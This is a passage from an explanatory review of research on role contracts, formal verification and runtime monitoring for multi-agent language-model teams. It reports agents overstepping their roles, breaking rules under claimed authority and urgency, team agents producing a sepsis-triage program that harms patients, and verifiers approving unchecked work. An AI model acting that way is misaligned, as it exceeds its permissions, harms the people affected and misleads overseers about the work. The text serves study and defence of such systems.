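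Studies disagree on whether these verifiers were even worth having. Kim and colleagues ran 155 tasks with Gemini-3 Flash and found that removing the verifier raised the average score by 5.5 points. *Global Coherence* (2026) reanalysed runs of six models on 28 tasks and found that the pass rate fell by 11 to 12 points without the verifier. Gemini-3 Flash was the most lenient of the three verifiers, which may explain part of the conflict. The grading may also contribute, because the default grader fails any run that lacks a sign-off file, which the verifier is responsible for writing. The same reanalysis found that the full team's lead over a fully informed single agent shrank from 35% against 16% under the default grading to 36% against 31% when a missing sign-off no longer counted as a failure.

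### Agents that do another role's work

An agent can also neglect its role by doing another agent's work. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) call this overstepping in *Mind Your Own Role*, giving the example of a code reviewer that rewrites the program instead of commenting on it. They tested small open models in ChatDev and MetaGPT, two frameworks that imitate a software company. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model in ChatDev, at least one agent overstepped on 43% of 1,200 tasks. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in MetaGPT, the figure was 25%. Overstepping was more common with smaller models, rising from 36% for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model to 56% for the smallest they tried.

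The rates of overstepping depend heavily on the role. On another 2,000 tasks, ChatDev's "chief executive" overstepped in 36%, its product chief in 32% and its code reviewer in 19%. The programmer, the tester and the technology chief all stayed below 2%. In this setting, most overstepping comes from roles that are supposed to direct or comment but start producing the work themselves.

GPT-4o judged whether agents overstepped their roles. It received every role's instructions and one agent's output, and was instructed to ignore quality and count only work that the agent actually did. An agent could therefore suggest a change to the code without overstepping, as long as it didn't make the change itself. Yang and colleagues labelled samples by hand without seeing GPT-4o's verdicts and agreed with it in 96 to 100% of cases, depending on the role. Agreement may be this high because the question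 is much easier than whether a chair weighed an argument.

Tasks in which agents overstepped their roles took 86% longer and scored 21% lower on quality. Difficult tasks might cause both the overstepping and the poor results, so this comparison alone does not show that overstepping does harm. But when Yang and colleagues adjusted the Qwen model's internal activity to keep agents in their roles, overstepping in ChatDev fell from 43% to 8% of tasks and quality rose by 11%, which suggests that overstepping itself lowers quality.

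More capable models overstep as well. Kim and colleagues compared teams whose limits were stated only in the prompt with teams whose limits the operating system enforced. Verifiers tried to edit the executor's code 256 times with prompt-only limits and 72 times with enforced limits, while the pass rates were statistically indistinguishable. But under enforcement, instances of executors doing planning work rose from 261 to 416. The enforced setting also cut executors off from the shared message history, so they may have planned for themselves because they knew less.

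### Pressure from above

These agents had little reason to break a rule except to save effort. *Beyond Goodhart's Law* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents other reasons. Its benchmark, MAC-Bench, starts from 847 rules that a language model extracted from privacy laws, security standards and similar texts. Other models turn the rules into 4,128 scenarios with simulated databases, servers and files, then rewrite the user's request to add pressure. For example, a request for a departmental salary report might come from the chief executive, carry a tight deadline, appeal for sympathy or leave the instructions vague.

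With no pressure, the six models in one comparison had compliance scores of 94 to 99%. A claim of authority alone lowered GPT-5's score from 99% to 40% and Claude 3.5's from 99% to 79%. On average, authority lowered compliance more than urgency, sympathy or vagueness did. This is also a paired comparison, because the task and rule stay fixed while the pressure changes.

The main test combined authority with urgency. Zhao and colleagues ran twelve models in AutoGen, a framework they configured so that a coordinating agent delegates to others. The models completed 82 to 98% of the tasks but had compliance scores of 18 to 52%. GPT-5 completed 98% of the tasks and scored 35% on compliance. They call the difference between the two figures, 63 points for GPT-5, the Machiavellian Gap.

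That number is hard to interpret. Success is a share of runs, but compliance is one minus the average severity-weighted share of applicable rules that the agent broke. A compliance score of 35% therefore does not mean that 35% of runs were clean, and subtracting it from a success rate mixes two units. The full definition compares the losses under pressure:

MG = |(CR_base − CR_adv) − (SR_base − SR_adv)|

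CR is the compliance rate, SR is the success rate, and the subscripts mark runs without and with pressure. Because the formula takes an absolute value, an agent that followed every rule but abandoned 60% of its tasks would have the same gap as one that finished every task but whose compliance rate fell by 60 points. The success and compliance rates themselves are more useful.

Zhao and colleagues also ran GPT-4o in four frameworks under the same combined pressure. The prompts in all four frameworks contained the same charter of obligations.

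| Framework | How it works | Success | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | One agent alternates reasoning and action | 88.5% | 72.1% |
| ChatDev | Agents debate decisions | 89.1% | 70.3% |
| MetaGPT | Agents follow fixed procedures | 91.8% | 65.7% |
| AutoGen | A coordinator delegates | 96.8% | 38.5% |

The single agent complied best, but the debating team came within two points of it, so AutoGen's lower compliance has more to do with how that team divides its work than with having several agents. Zhao and colleagues blame a diffusion of responsibility, in which each agent attends to its own subtask and none keeps track of the whole policy. The success and compliance rates fit that explanation but do not test it. They also do not show which role broke the rules, because MAC-Bench scores the trace of the whole team.

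### A duty that belongs to nobody

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, looked for diffusion of responsibility in agents' transcripts. In their main task, agents build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The program should catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Treatment costs $4,000 and discharge costs $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 have sepsis, so even a program that treated only the 27 patients needed to reach 95% would cost an average of $1,445 per patient. No program can meet both targets, and the experiment measures what the agents give up.

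In one condition, a single agent did the whole job. In the other, a project manager divided it into eight modules and gave each to a different coder. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's program caught 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases than the single agent's program did. The gap was 36 points with Claude Opus 4.7, 35 with Opus 4.6, 5 with Opus 4.1 and only 1 with Sonnet 4.6.

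Stronger models did not always make worse teams. In a second task, agents built a news recommender meant to attract views while avoiding misinformation, and Mythos Preview had the smallest gap between team and single agent, at 3 points, against 12 to 17 for the other models. Even a perfect recommender would have missed the target of at most 5% misinformation, because the program had to list 50 of the 90 test articles and about half of the 90 were misinformation, but the comparison between team and single agent still holds. On a third set of tasks, writing consulting proposals, Opus 4.1 showed the clearest gap in ethical quality.

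To find the cause, Srinivasan and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the sepsis transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the assembled program on real data, noticed that it would harm patients, and tried to fix it. With Mythos Preview, teams did all three less often than single agents. Across the five models, single agents had a 24-point safety advantage over teams, which shrank to 4 points after adjusting for these behaviours. This is good evidence for diffusion of responsibility, but the behaviours were not randomly assigned, so something else may drive both them and the outcome. Sonnet also had access to each run's outcome when it read the transcripts, although it had to support every finding with a quotation. In the recommender task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

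The coders in these teams had not necessarily broken their roles. Each had a module to write, and Srinivasan and colleagues acknowledge that staying within an assigned task can be sensible. If every coder had a contract for its own module, all eight could meet their contracts while the assembled program sent sepsis patients home. No monitor would report a breach, because no role included a duty to prevent that harm. A contract strict enough to stop Yang and colleagues' reviewers from changing the code could make this worse by also stopping a coder who noticed the harm from fixing it in another module.

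In the sepsis task, naming one coder as safety lead, with responsibility for the whole system and permission to change any module, raised the safety score by 26 points on average. Having the manager write a safety specification and share it with everybody raised the score by 15 points, and combining the two measures raised it by 32. Only the combination reliably brought teams back to the level of single agents. In the recommender task, teams using the combination came within a few points of single agents for every model except Opus 4.6, which remained 8 points short. Ordinary reviews, safety reviews and telling every coder to take personal responsibility for the whole system did not reliably close the gap.

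The specification seems to work differently from the safety lead. It did not make agents test the program or notice harm more often, so Srinivasan and colleagues infer that it made them more cautious in their own modules. Caution alone can earn a high safety score in this experiment, since a program that treated every patient would score perfectly, at a cost of $4,000 per patient. All five models belong to Anthropic's Claude family, and the safety lead has not been tested with teams built on other models.

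### Which duties fail most

Older figures probably understate the problem. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) sorted the failures in 1,642 recorded runs of multi-agent systems into 14 types. Disobeying a role specification accounted for 1.5% of them, but that category mainly covers agents that behave like a different role. Missing or incomplete verification accounted for another 8.2% and incorrect verification for 9.1%, often because a verifier had made only superficial checks, which is also a failure to carry out its role. Some role failures, such as a chair counting votes, would also be hard to spot in a transcript.

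Later experiments suggest that agents fail more often at duties that need more judgment. Agents rarely repeat a false statement when the correct one is in a document they have to consult anyway. They do much worse at deciding whether software meets its requirements, whether one good argument should outweigh three poor ones, or which caveats a summary has to keep. Unfortunately, the duty that models perform best in these experiments is also the easiest to write as a contract. Staying within a role is an exception, because small models often fail at it even though a monitor can check much of it by looking at which files an agent tries to change.

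The laboratory tasks leave out much of ordinary work. The chairs in Xie and colleagues' study could not ask a reviewer to explain a vague objection or send a report back to a witness, as a person in that position might do to recover. RI-Bench also has no matched condition without a hierarchy, so a model that read the same testimony outside a hierarchy might drop just as many caveats. Srinivasan and colleagues chose goals that cannot both be met, and a missing safety lead may matter less in jobs where safety and cost rarely conflict.

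Paired inputs also have a limitation, because experimenters choose cases in which the shortcut gives the wrong answer. Suppose that one submission in 50 at a real conference had a vague majority and a detailed dissenter. A chair that followed such majorities 71% of the time, as GLM-5.3 did, would make a questionable decision for that reason on fewer than 2 submissions in 100. The organizers might not notice the problem for a long time unless they deliberately tested the system on such cases.

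## What proofs about composing contracts establish

Proofs can settle whether the refund team will pay the right customers if every agent keeps its contract. Long before anyone built agents from language models, computer scientists showed that role contracts that fit together guarantee a property of the whole team. Some conditions for the proof are hard to meet when agents share a conversation, and the team's success doesn't prove that any agent kept its contract.

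### Contracts as sets of runs

The proofs treat a behaviour as one complete trace of the whole team and its surroundings. An agent M is the set of all traces that could occur with that agent in its role, whatever the others do. A contract is a pair (A, G), where A is the set of traces on which the assumption holds and G is the set on which the guarantee holds. The agent satisfies the contract if

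M ⊆ G ∪ ¬A

where ¬A is every trace outside A. In other words, on every trace the agent can take part in, either the guarantee holds or the assumption has failed. Benveniste and colleagues use this definition, which builds on a general model of contracts by Benveniste, Caillaud and Passerone (2007).

The other definitions are shorter if G already includes ¬A. Adding those traces to G does not change which agents satisfy the contract. With that convention:

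- A contract is consistent if some agent could satisfy it, so G must not be empty.
- A contract is compatible if some surroundings could meet its assumption, so A must not be empty.
- A contract (A′, G′) refines (A, G) if it assumes no more and guarantees no less, so A ⊆ A′ and G′ ⊆ G.
- Two contracts compose into one with the guarantee G₁ ∩ G₂ and the assumption (A₁ ∩ A₂) ∪ ¬(G₁ ∩ G₂).

The composed assumption is the largest set of traces on which both roles' assumptions hold whenever both roles keep their guarantees. Two roles together often need less from outside than they do separately. For example, the policy checker's guarantee satisfies the refund agent's assumption, so the pair assumes only that the policy service works.

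Consistency in this sense is a weak test. Suppose a contract requires the policy checker to answer every request and never to answer while the policy service is down. Some traces have no outage, so G is not empty, but no real agent can satisfy this contract during an outage.

### From the roles to the system goal

A trace of the team has to be possible for every agent in it, so the team's traces are the intersection of the agents' sets. If each agent meets its contract and the composed contract refines the system's contract, then

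M₁ ∩ … ∩ Mₙ ⊆ G₁ ∩ … ∩ Gₙ ⊆ G_system

The first inclusion holds because each agent meets its contract, and the second holds because of the refinement, so the proof is complete. Checking the refinement for a particular set of contracts is the hard part.

In the refund team example, the system assumes that the customer's message gives the right order and amount and that the policy service returns the current policy. For simplicity, a customer qualifies whenever the amount is within the limit. The planner guarantees that it passes on the order and amount from the message. The policy checker guarantees that it approves only what the planner sent, only after reading the policy, and only within the limit. The refund agent guarantees that it pays only what is specified in an approval, and only once.

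The refund agent guarantees that every payment had an approval. The policy checker guarantees that the amount was within the current limit, and the planner guarantees that the order and amount were the customer's. So nobody receives a refund without qualifying for it.

The system goal also requires that every customer who qualifies gets a refund, but the contracts do not guarantee this. A policy checker that refuses every request still satisfies its contract, even though no customer gets a refund. To prove this part of the goal, the contracts must also require the agents to pass on every request, approve every request within the limit and pay every approved refund. For a team of four agents, finding such gaps may be the most useful result of attempting the proof. The sepsis teams that Srinivasan and colleagues studied had a gap of this kind.

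The proof does not involve the verifier. If the other three agents keep their contracts, the verifier's check is redundant, and the proof still holds if the verifier approves everything. The shop wants a verifier because the other agents sometimes fail, and a proof of this form does not cover those failures.

Designers can also work out what contract a missing part would have to meet, given the contracts for the whole system and for the part that exists. The 2023 paper *Some Algebraic Aspects of Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* does this with an operation called the quotient.

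### Circular assumptions

Roles in a team often depend on each other, and both can then satisfy their contracts while producing wrong output. Suppose the policy checker learns from the verifier's corrections, and the verifier relies on the policy checker's notes. The policy checker guarantees accurate notes if the corrections are accurate, and the verifier guarantees accurate corrections if the notes are accurate. If all the notes and corrections in a run are wrong, both contracts are still satisfied, because each agent's assumption has failed.

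The simplest rule for combining two components requires one to guarantee the other's assumption without any help from it. *Abstraction and Learning for Infinite-State Compositional Verification* (2013) notes that this rule treats the two components differently and does not support circular reasoning. Other rules do allow circular reasoning, but *On the Completeness of Compositional Reasoning Methods* (2010) warns that reasoning with them can be delicate.

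Circular reasoning about contracts is sound if each guarantee depends only on earlier events. Suppose the policy checker guarantees accurate notes on each case as long as all corrections on earlier cases were accurate, and the verifier guarantees an accurate correction as long as all notes so far were accurate. The first note depends on no correction, so it is accurate. That makes the first correction accurate, which makes the second note accurate, and so on for every later case, so neither agent can make the first error.

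This argument applies only to safety properties, whose violations always happen at a definite point in the trace. It does not work for promises that something will eventually happen. If the refund agent must pay once the verifier confirms, and the verifier must confirm once it sees a payment, both can wait forever without breaking their contracts. Adding deadlines does not help unless one of the two must act without waiting for the other.

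In *Contract-based Design and Verification of Multi-Agent Systems with Quantitative Temporal Requirements*, Dewes and Dimitrova (2024) build these restrictions into their definition. All assumptions and guarantees must be safety properties, and the other agents' guarantees must together imply each agent's assumption. No agent can break its own assumption or another agent's guarantee by choosing a bad output. The last restriction is easy to violate in contracts written in English. For example, "The database contains no unapproved payment" would be a bad guarantee for the policy checker, because the refund agent could break it.

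### A met goal does not certify the parts

The rule does not work in reverse, because luck or another role's repairs can keep the team's traces inside G_system.

Dewes and Dimitrova prove a completeness theorem, which states that if a system meets its specification, then some contract exists that the system satisfies and that implies the specification. The proof constructs this contract by copying each agent's actual behaviour into its guarantee, so a policy checker that approves everything would get a contract to approve everything.

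Outcomes do provide statistical evidence about a role, but often not much. If 95% of refund requests are legitimate, a policy checker that approves everything is right 95% of the time, and a careful one that makes occasional mistakes might manage 98%. To tell them apart by their results, with a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the shop needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.95 × 0.05 + 0.98 × 0.02) / (0.98 − 0.95)²

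runs of each. This comes to 585, and a slightly more exact formula gives 588, so about 590. If the verifier repairs half of either checker's mistakes, the team's success rates become 97.5% and 99%, and the shop needs about 1,200 runs of each.

A monitor that looks for the policy lookup reports the negligent checker in its first run. If the checker skips the lookup in one run out of ten, the monitor has a 95% chance of seeing at least one breach in 29 runs. These figures don't apply to a duty that leaves no mark in the trace, such as weighing an argument.

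### When the assumption is false

A contract holds vacuously on every trace where its assumption fails, so a high compliance rate can be meaningless. Suppose the policy service returns an outdated policy in a tenth of cases, and the policy checker approves anything in those cases but no others. The checker's compliance rate is still 100%, because its contract assumes the policy is current. The shop would learn more by separately counting runs where the guarantee held, runs where it failed and runs where the assumption failed.

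Every agent satisfies an incompatible contract, because the contract's assumption can never hold. Less extreme versions are easy to write by accident. If a shop began every contract with "assuming that no customer tries to mislead the agent", its agents would probably have a very high compliance rate, because the contracts would require nothing of them when a customer did try to mislead them.

Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, propose replacing this all-or-nothing rule with one under which a small violation of the assumption weakens the guarantee by at most a proportional amount. This requires a way to measure how far a behaviour is from an acceptable one. Such measures exist for time and for physical signals, but Bensalem and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has one for the meaning of a plan or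 a message.

### Contracts that hold most of the time

Language-model agents rarely keep a contract on every trace, so researchers attach probabilities. Let pᵢ be the probability that role i keeps its contract in a run. If the shop knows only these numbers, the best lower bound it can give is

P(all roles keep their contracts) ≥ 1 − [(1 − p₁) + … + (1 − pₙ)]

because the team does worst when no two failures ever fall in the same run. Three roles at 0.98 give at least 0.94, and ten give at least 0.80.

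The chain rule gives the exact value. For three roles,

P(all three) = p₁ × p₂|₁ × p₃|₁₂

where p₂|₁ is the probability that the second role keeps its contract given that the first did, and p₃|₁₂ is the same for the third role given the first two. The shop has to estimate these conditional probabilities from runs of the actual team. A policy checker that scores 0.98 on tidy test requests may do worse on what the planner really sends. The estimates also expire when a provider updates the model.

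Bensalem and colleagues also add the probability of each pair of failures occurring together to the bound above, and mistakenly present the result as a lower bound when it is an upper bound. If three roles each fail 2% of the time, always in the same runs, their expression gives 0.94 + 3 × 0.02 = 1.00, but the true probability that no role fails is 0.98. Adding the probabilities for only two of the three pairs would give a valid lower bound, which is 0.98 in this example.

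Bensalem and colleagues also disagree with Bhardwaj about agents that run on the same model and tend to fail together. Bhardwaj multiplies the agents' probabilities and warns that the product is too optimistic in this case. Bensalem and colleagues call the bounds too pessimistic, which is correct for a chain in which every role has to succeed. If ten roles each succeed with probability 0.98, the probability that all ten succeed is 0.82 when they are independent and 0.98 when they always fail in the same runs.

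Bhardwaj's worry is justified when one role is a backup for another. Suppose the policy checker and the verifier each miss 2% of bad requests. If their misses are independent, 0.04% of bad requests get past both. If they miss the same requests because they run on the same model, 2% get past both, 50 times as many. Sharing a model therefore makes it more likely both that all contracts hold in a given run and that a bad refund gets past the two checks.

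### Whether agents can meet the conditions for composition

Bhardwaj's composition theorem concerns a chain in which agent A hands its work to agent B. If both meet their contracts, the chain meets the combined contract provided that four conditions hold:

- **Interface compatibility:** A's output is of a type that B accepts.
- **Assumption discharge:** A's final state, together with a condition on the handoff, implies B's precondition.
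- **Governance consistency:** B's rules do not forbid any action that A's rules allow.
- **Recovery independence:** After A corrects a breach, the resulting state still satisfies B's precondition.

Sharing a model does not affect these conditions, since they concern only the contracts and the states that agents leave behind. Sharing a context can affect two of them, assumption discharge and recovery. If the refund agent receives only a structured approval, its precondition has to cover just a few fields. Assumption discharge is much harder to establish if the agent reads the policy checker's whole conversation, because the precondition then has to cover everything in it, including whatever the customer wrote. Recovery is harder because a shared conversation keeps withdrawn approvals. If the policy checker approves $140 and withdraws the approval after the monitor objects, the refund agent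 can still read the approval and act on it.

Governance consistency fails for almost any team that divides duties sensibly, whatever its agents share, because one agent's rules allow an action that the next agent's rules forbid. For example, the policy checker is allowed to issue approvals and the refund agent is not. Bhardwaj presumably intends the condition to rule out conflicting policies. It works if each rule names the agent it applies to, so that "the refund agent may not approve" does not restrict the policy checker. The theorem's conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a team that fails one of them may still be safe, but the theorem does not apply to it.

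For the probabilistic version, Bhardwaj adds a fifth condition, that B's success on an input that meets its contract must not depend on what happened inside A. Bhardwaj considers this satisfied when the agents use separate instances of a model or different providers. But separate instances of the same model share the same weaknesses, and Bensalem and colleagues point out that even different frontier models share much of their training data. A shared context breaks the condition more directly, because B then reads A's internal reasoning. When the condition holds, a chain of five agents that each succeed with probability 0.95, with four handoffs that each succeed with probability 0.98, has a success probability of at least 0.95⁵ × 0.98⁴, or about 0.71. Without any assumption about how failures coincide, the bound is 0.67, so independence adds little in this example.

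Bhardwaj applies similar arithmetic to the steps of a single agent. An agent that complies with probability 0.99 at each of 100 independent steps complies at all of them only 37% of the time. If it can repair 95% of its breaches, the chance that it repairs every breach is at least 1 − 100 × 0.01 × 0.05, or 95%. The bound applies to breaches the agent can repair, such as a rude message followed by an apology, but not to what Bhardwaj calls hard constraints, where a single violation counts as a failure.

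### An argument for three layers of contracts

Bensalem and colleagues use the chain rule to argue for a design in which an agent's plan must pass three contracts in sequence. A user layer compares the plan with the user's intentions and with policy. An operational layer checks whether the system may act under current conditions, and a functional layer controls execution. Each layer's guarantee supplies the next layer's assumption.

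In their example, a caregiver asks a service robot to visit rooms 12, 15 and 18. The user layer can reject a plan that enters a room during rest hours. Only the operational layer can discover that room 15 is closed for a clinical procedure, and only the functional layer can stop the robot when a resident steps into the corridor. No check of the plan alone could have covered the last two, however careful it was. (Yi Dong and Xiaowei Huang, two of those making this argument, had earlier called for more systematic design of a single guardrail on a model's inputs and outputs.)

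They respond to several objections. One is that training could make a model safe without such a structure. They see training as a complement to contracts and doubt that it can replace them where somebody has to certify the system. Another is that three checks take too long, and they reply that the design is for agents with time to deliberate. They concede that a layer that blocks every action would count as safe, and that their theory does not weigh safety against usefulness.

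The argument about timing is convincing, and it applies to the refund team too, since a check of the planner's request cannot establish that the policy service will be working when the policy checker needs it. The argument for exactly three stages is less convincing because it depends on dividing safety into these three kinds, and a refund team has no robot arm to control. Bensalem and colleagues also say that a single component that checks all three things at the right moments implicitly reproduces the three stages, which makes the claim hard to refute. Their design covers only single agents, and they say that a team would need a further layer to trace each message's authority back to a verified person.

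### How well decomposition has worked

In practice, it has been hard to reduce the work of verification by using contracts. Researchers originally hoped contracts would help because several small parts should be easier to check than one large system. A system of ten components with ten states each can have 10 billion combined states. *You assume, we guarantee* (Henzinger, Qadeer and Rajamani, 1998) reports that success depended critically on constructing suitable abstraction modules, simplified stand-ins for other parts of the system.

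Writing the assumptions by hand was another obstacle, and Cobleigh's thesis, *Automating and evaluating assume-guarantee reasoning*, presents an algorithm that learns them. Cobleigh, Avrunin and Lori Clarke then tried every way of splitting each of a set of example systems into two parts, using two verification tools. Splitting let them verify a larger system than checking the whole at once in only a few cases, and even then the system was only a few sizes larger. They called the result discouraging, though preliminary, and published a longer version of the study as *Breaking up is hard to do* (2008).

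Dewes and Dimitrova report mixed results on six small systems with three to six agents. Their contracts cover goals that agents can meet to varying degrees. In one example, two vehicles can deliver goods to a building site and a third provides a video feed. Each vehicle's own task counts for a sixth of the total score and their shared task for half. If the weather is always bad and calls keep coming, the best possible score is 5/6. The team can reach it if both delivery vehicles lose half of their own score by driving in bad weather, or if one of them gives up its own task entirely. The contract specifies which option the team takes. A similar contract could help teams with conflicting targets, such as those in the sepsis task.

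The table gives the time in seconds to verify each system by contracts, to recheck it after a change to one agent, and to verify it as a whole.

| System | By contracts | Recheck after one change | Whole system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery vehicles | 329 | 24 | over 30 minutes |
| Collaborative tasks | 50 | 4 | 34 |
| Collaborative tasks, scaled up | 156 | 13 | 289 |
| Helping robots, 3 agents | 1.5 | 0.2 | 1.3 |
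| Helping robots, 5 agents | 15.7 | 3.1 | 9.1 |
| Synchronized response | 439 | 10 | over 30 minutes |

Verifying agents with contracts was faster than verifying the whole system for three of the six systems and slower for the other three. Rechecking only a changed agent was faster every time, which suggests that contracts may be most useful when a team replaces one agent and keeps the rest. But each agent in these tests was a small finite-state machine, and nobody can write a language model in that form.

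*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent verification, describes how verification becomes harder as the number of agents grows. Checking a standard temporal property of one agent's finite model takes polynomial time in the size of the model. For several agents running together, the problem is PSPACE-complete in the size of their separate descriptions, so there is probably no efficient method for the worst case. No algorithm can determine in general what a group of agents could force to happen if the agents remember everything but cannot see each other's internal state. The two studies of multi-agent verification in the survey avoid these problems by treating the whole system as a single automaton. The survey lists contracts between agents as an open research direction.

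These results concern checking all possible runs in advance. A runtime monitor follows only the run that happens, and according to the survey, an automaton-based monitor does a constant amount of work per action.

### What developers can verify before deployment

Although a language model is too complex to verify in this way, the workflow around it is often a simple graph. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that extracts this graph automatically from programs written in four common agent frameworks. The tool runs six structural checks, such as whether every step can reach an exit. It can also check a rule about the order of steps by combining the graph with a small automaton for the rule and searching all the combined states for a path that breaks the rule. In one example, a developer adds a step that drafts replies to ordinary emails but forgets to connect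 it to the step that sends them. The tool reports the path to the dead end, whereas a runtime monitor would detect the problem only once an ordinary email arrived.

Xavier and colleagues tested the tool on 18 workflows they had written themselves, some with deliberate defects. It found that five had structural defects and ten had no human approval step, though the researchers concede that some of those ten may not need one. It also found a missing review that 10 random simulated runs of the same workflow had missed. These figures do not show how common such defects are in practice.

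For the refund team, Agentproof could prove that every path to the payment tool passes through the policy checker, but not that the policy checker checks anything, because Agentproof does not analyze the model's output. If the developers made the policy lookup a fixed step in the graph instead of leaving it to the agent, the same analysis could prove that no payment happens without a lookup.

A proof of this kind also depends on labels and formulas that people can get wrong. In one of the four frameworks, the tool recognizes a human reviewer by the word "human" in the step's name. One of its example rules is meant to require approval for software deployments, but it requires the approval to follow the deployment, so a workflow that deploys before asking for approval would pass.

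In *Lean4Agent*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) go further by giving every step of a workflow a precondition and a postcondition. A language model writes these conditions from the step's instructions, and the proof language Lean checks that earlier steps establish everything a later step needs. One workflow failed because its verification step had no access to the evidence it needed from an earlier conversation. Another failed because it judged all the options of a multiple-choice question in the same conversation, so earlier judgments could influence later ones.

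Workflows that passed the check also performed better than those that failed it. Across five models, they solved 58% of 50 hard software problems, against 43%, and correctly answered 37% of 100 questions about research papers, against 28%. But each comparison used only three passing and three failing workflows, so a few unusually good or bad ones could account for much of the difference. Wang and colleagues reviewed 1,460 of the conditions by hand and found 36 errors, and correcting these did not change whether any workflow passed.

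The proof relies on an assumption that Wang and colleagues call LLMExec. It states that if a step's precondition holds, the model can produce a result that satisfies the postcondition:

if the state Π satisfies preᵢ, then some possible result Π′ of step i satisfies postᵢ

The word "can" makes this assumption weak. Even a verifier that approves everything satisfies it, because that verifier could have produced a correct verdict. The proof establishes that the workflow would work as a whole if every step did its job. Lean4Agent separately tests whether each step did so in a particular run by checking the recorded trace. It uses Lean or ordinary programs for conditions that a program can evaluate and an LLM judge for the rest.

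In one run, GPT-5.2 tried to repair a bug in Django, a web framework, using a workflow that had passed the check in Lean. It fixed a symptom but missed the cause, and the verification step treated the fix as verified even though tests were still failing. The check of the trace identified that step as the point of failure. Wang and colleagues' system then rewrote the step's instructions to require the relevant tests, and the next attempt succeeded.

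## What a monitor can decide from a single run

Wang and colleagues found the faulty verification step in the Django repair by checking the trace after the run had ended. A runtime monitor has less information because it must give a verdict before the rest of the run has happened. It can report some breaches as soon as they occur and others only when the session ends. Even then, it cannot decide whether the agent met some duties, because they concern what the agent would have done with different input.

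### From a sentence to an automaton

Xiao and colleagues write ContrAgent's contracts in linear temporal logic on finite traces. A formula in this logic combines statements that are true or false at each step, such as "this step is a refund", with "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and four temporal operators:

- **X p** (next): p holds at the next step.
- **F p** (eventually): p holds now or at some later step.
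- **G p** (always): p holds now and at every later step.
- **p U q** (until): q holds now or at some later step, and p holds at every step before that.

"No refund before approval" becomes

(¬refund U approval) ∨ G ¬refund

In words, either no refund happens until there is an approval, or no refund happens at all. The formula needs the part after "or" because U requires the approval to occur eventually. Without that part, a session in which a customer only asks about opening hours would break the rule. (One of Xiao and colleagues' examples leaves it out, so it requires an approval in every session.)

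A program can translate any such formula into a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed set of states that changes state as it reads events. The automaton for this rule has three states and starts in Waiting. Each cell gives the next state.

| Current state | Approval | Refund | Any other event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | Approved | Violated | Waiting |
| Approved | Approved | Approved | Approved |
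| Violated | Violated | Violated | Violated |

A run complies if it ends in Waiting or Approved. If the events are a policy lookup, an approval and a refund, the automaton stays in Waiting after the lookup, moves to Approved after the approval and remains there after the refund. If the refund follows the lookup without an approval, the automaton moves from Waiting to Violated.

This automaton never leaves the Approved state, so a single approval would cover any number of later refunds. A shop that handles several orders in one session needs a separate copy of the automaton for each order.

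### How ContrAgent builds a contract

ContrAgent separates classifying events from checking their order. For each event, ordinary code evaluates a list of predicates, which are true-or-false tests. Call(refund) is true when the agent calls the refund tool, and OutHas tests whether a tool's result matches a pattern. Numeric predicates compare a quantity, such as the amount of a refund or the number of refunds so far, with a bound. The automaton that checks the order reads only the resulting true and false values. Counters and stored values stay outside the automaton, so its number of states remains finite however long the session lasts.

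In one of Xiao and colleagues' examples, a contract limits refunds to $42, and the agent proposes a $50 refund after an approval has occurred. The predicate for a refund call is true and the predicate for an amount of at most $42 is false, so the guarantee fails before the refund goes through.

Each contract has one automaton for its assumption and another for its guarantee. Predicates about the agent's own calls and their arguments belong to the agent. Predicates about tool results, user input, permissions and other agents' actions belong to its environment. The assumption may use only environment predicates, so an agent cannot escape its guarantee by making calls that directly violate the assumption.

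Only the agent's actions count as steps. ContrAgent adds a tool's result to the record of the call that produced it, so X refers to the agent's next action, not the tool's reply. If ContrAgent blocks a call, it removes the call from the trace, and the agent can try again.

ContrAgent stores the part of the formula that the run still has to satisfy and rewrites it after each event. This saves the work of building the whole automaton in advance, and the rewrites take no longer as the session goes on. However, ContrAgent detects a breach only when the remaining formula simplifies to "false", so it may report a breach some time after the breach became unavoidable.

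The published predicates compare numbers only with constants. The refund monitor described at the start stores whatever limit the policy service returns, so it would need one more predicate to compare a new amount with that limit. Adding this predicate would be harmless because the limit is already on record. Rules that relate numbers at different steps more freely can be impossible to monitor. According to *Monitoring Data-aware Temporal Properties (Extended Version)* (2026), no procedure can compute the right verdict in every case when such rules use linear arithmetic over the real numbers.

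### Four verdicts on an unfinished run

Because an unfinished run can still go either way, a monitor needs more than "satisfied" and "violated". *Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces* (2020) defines four verdicts:

- **Permanently satisfied:** the run satisfies the rule, and so does every possible continuation.
- **Currently satisfied:** the run would satisfy the rule if it ended now, but some continuation would break it.
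- **Currently violated:** the run would break the rule if it ended now, but some continuation would satisfy it.
- **Permanently violated:** the run breaks the rule, and no continuation can repair it.

The table shows three rules applied throughout one session. "Eventually confirmed" is written as G(refund → F confirmation), where the arrow means "if … then". "Confirmed within two actions" is written as G(refund → (X confirmation ∨ X X confirmation)).

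| Event | No refund before approval | Eventually confirmed | Confirmed within two actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy lookup | currently satisfied | currently satisfied | currently satisfied |
| Approval | permanently satisfied | currently satisfied | currently satisfied |
| Refund | permanently satisfied | currently violated | currently violated |
| Order lookup | permanently satisfied | currently violated | currently violated |
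| Order lookup | permanently satisfied | currently violated | permanently violated |
| Confirmation | permanently satisfied | currently satisfied | permanently violated |
| Session ends | satisfied | satisfied | violated |

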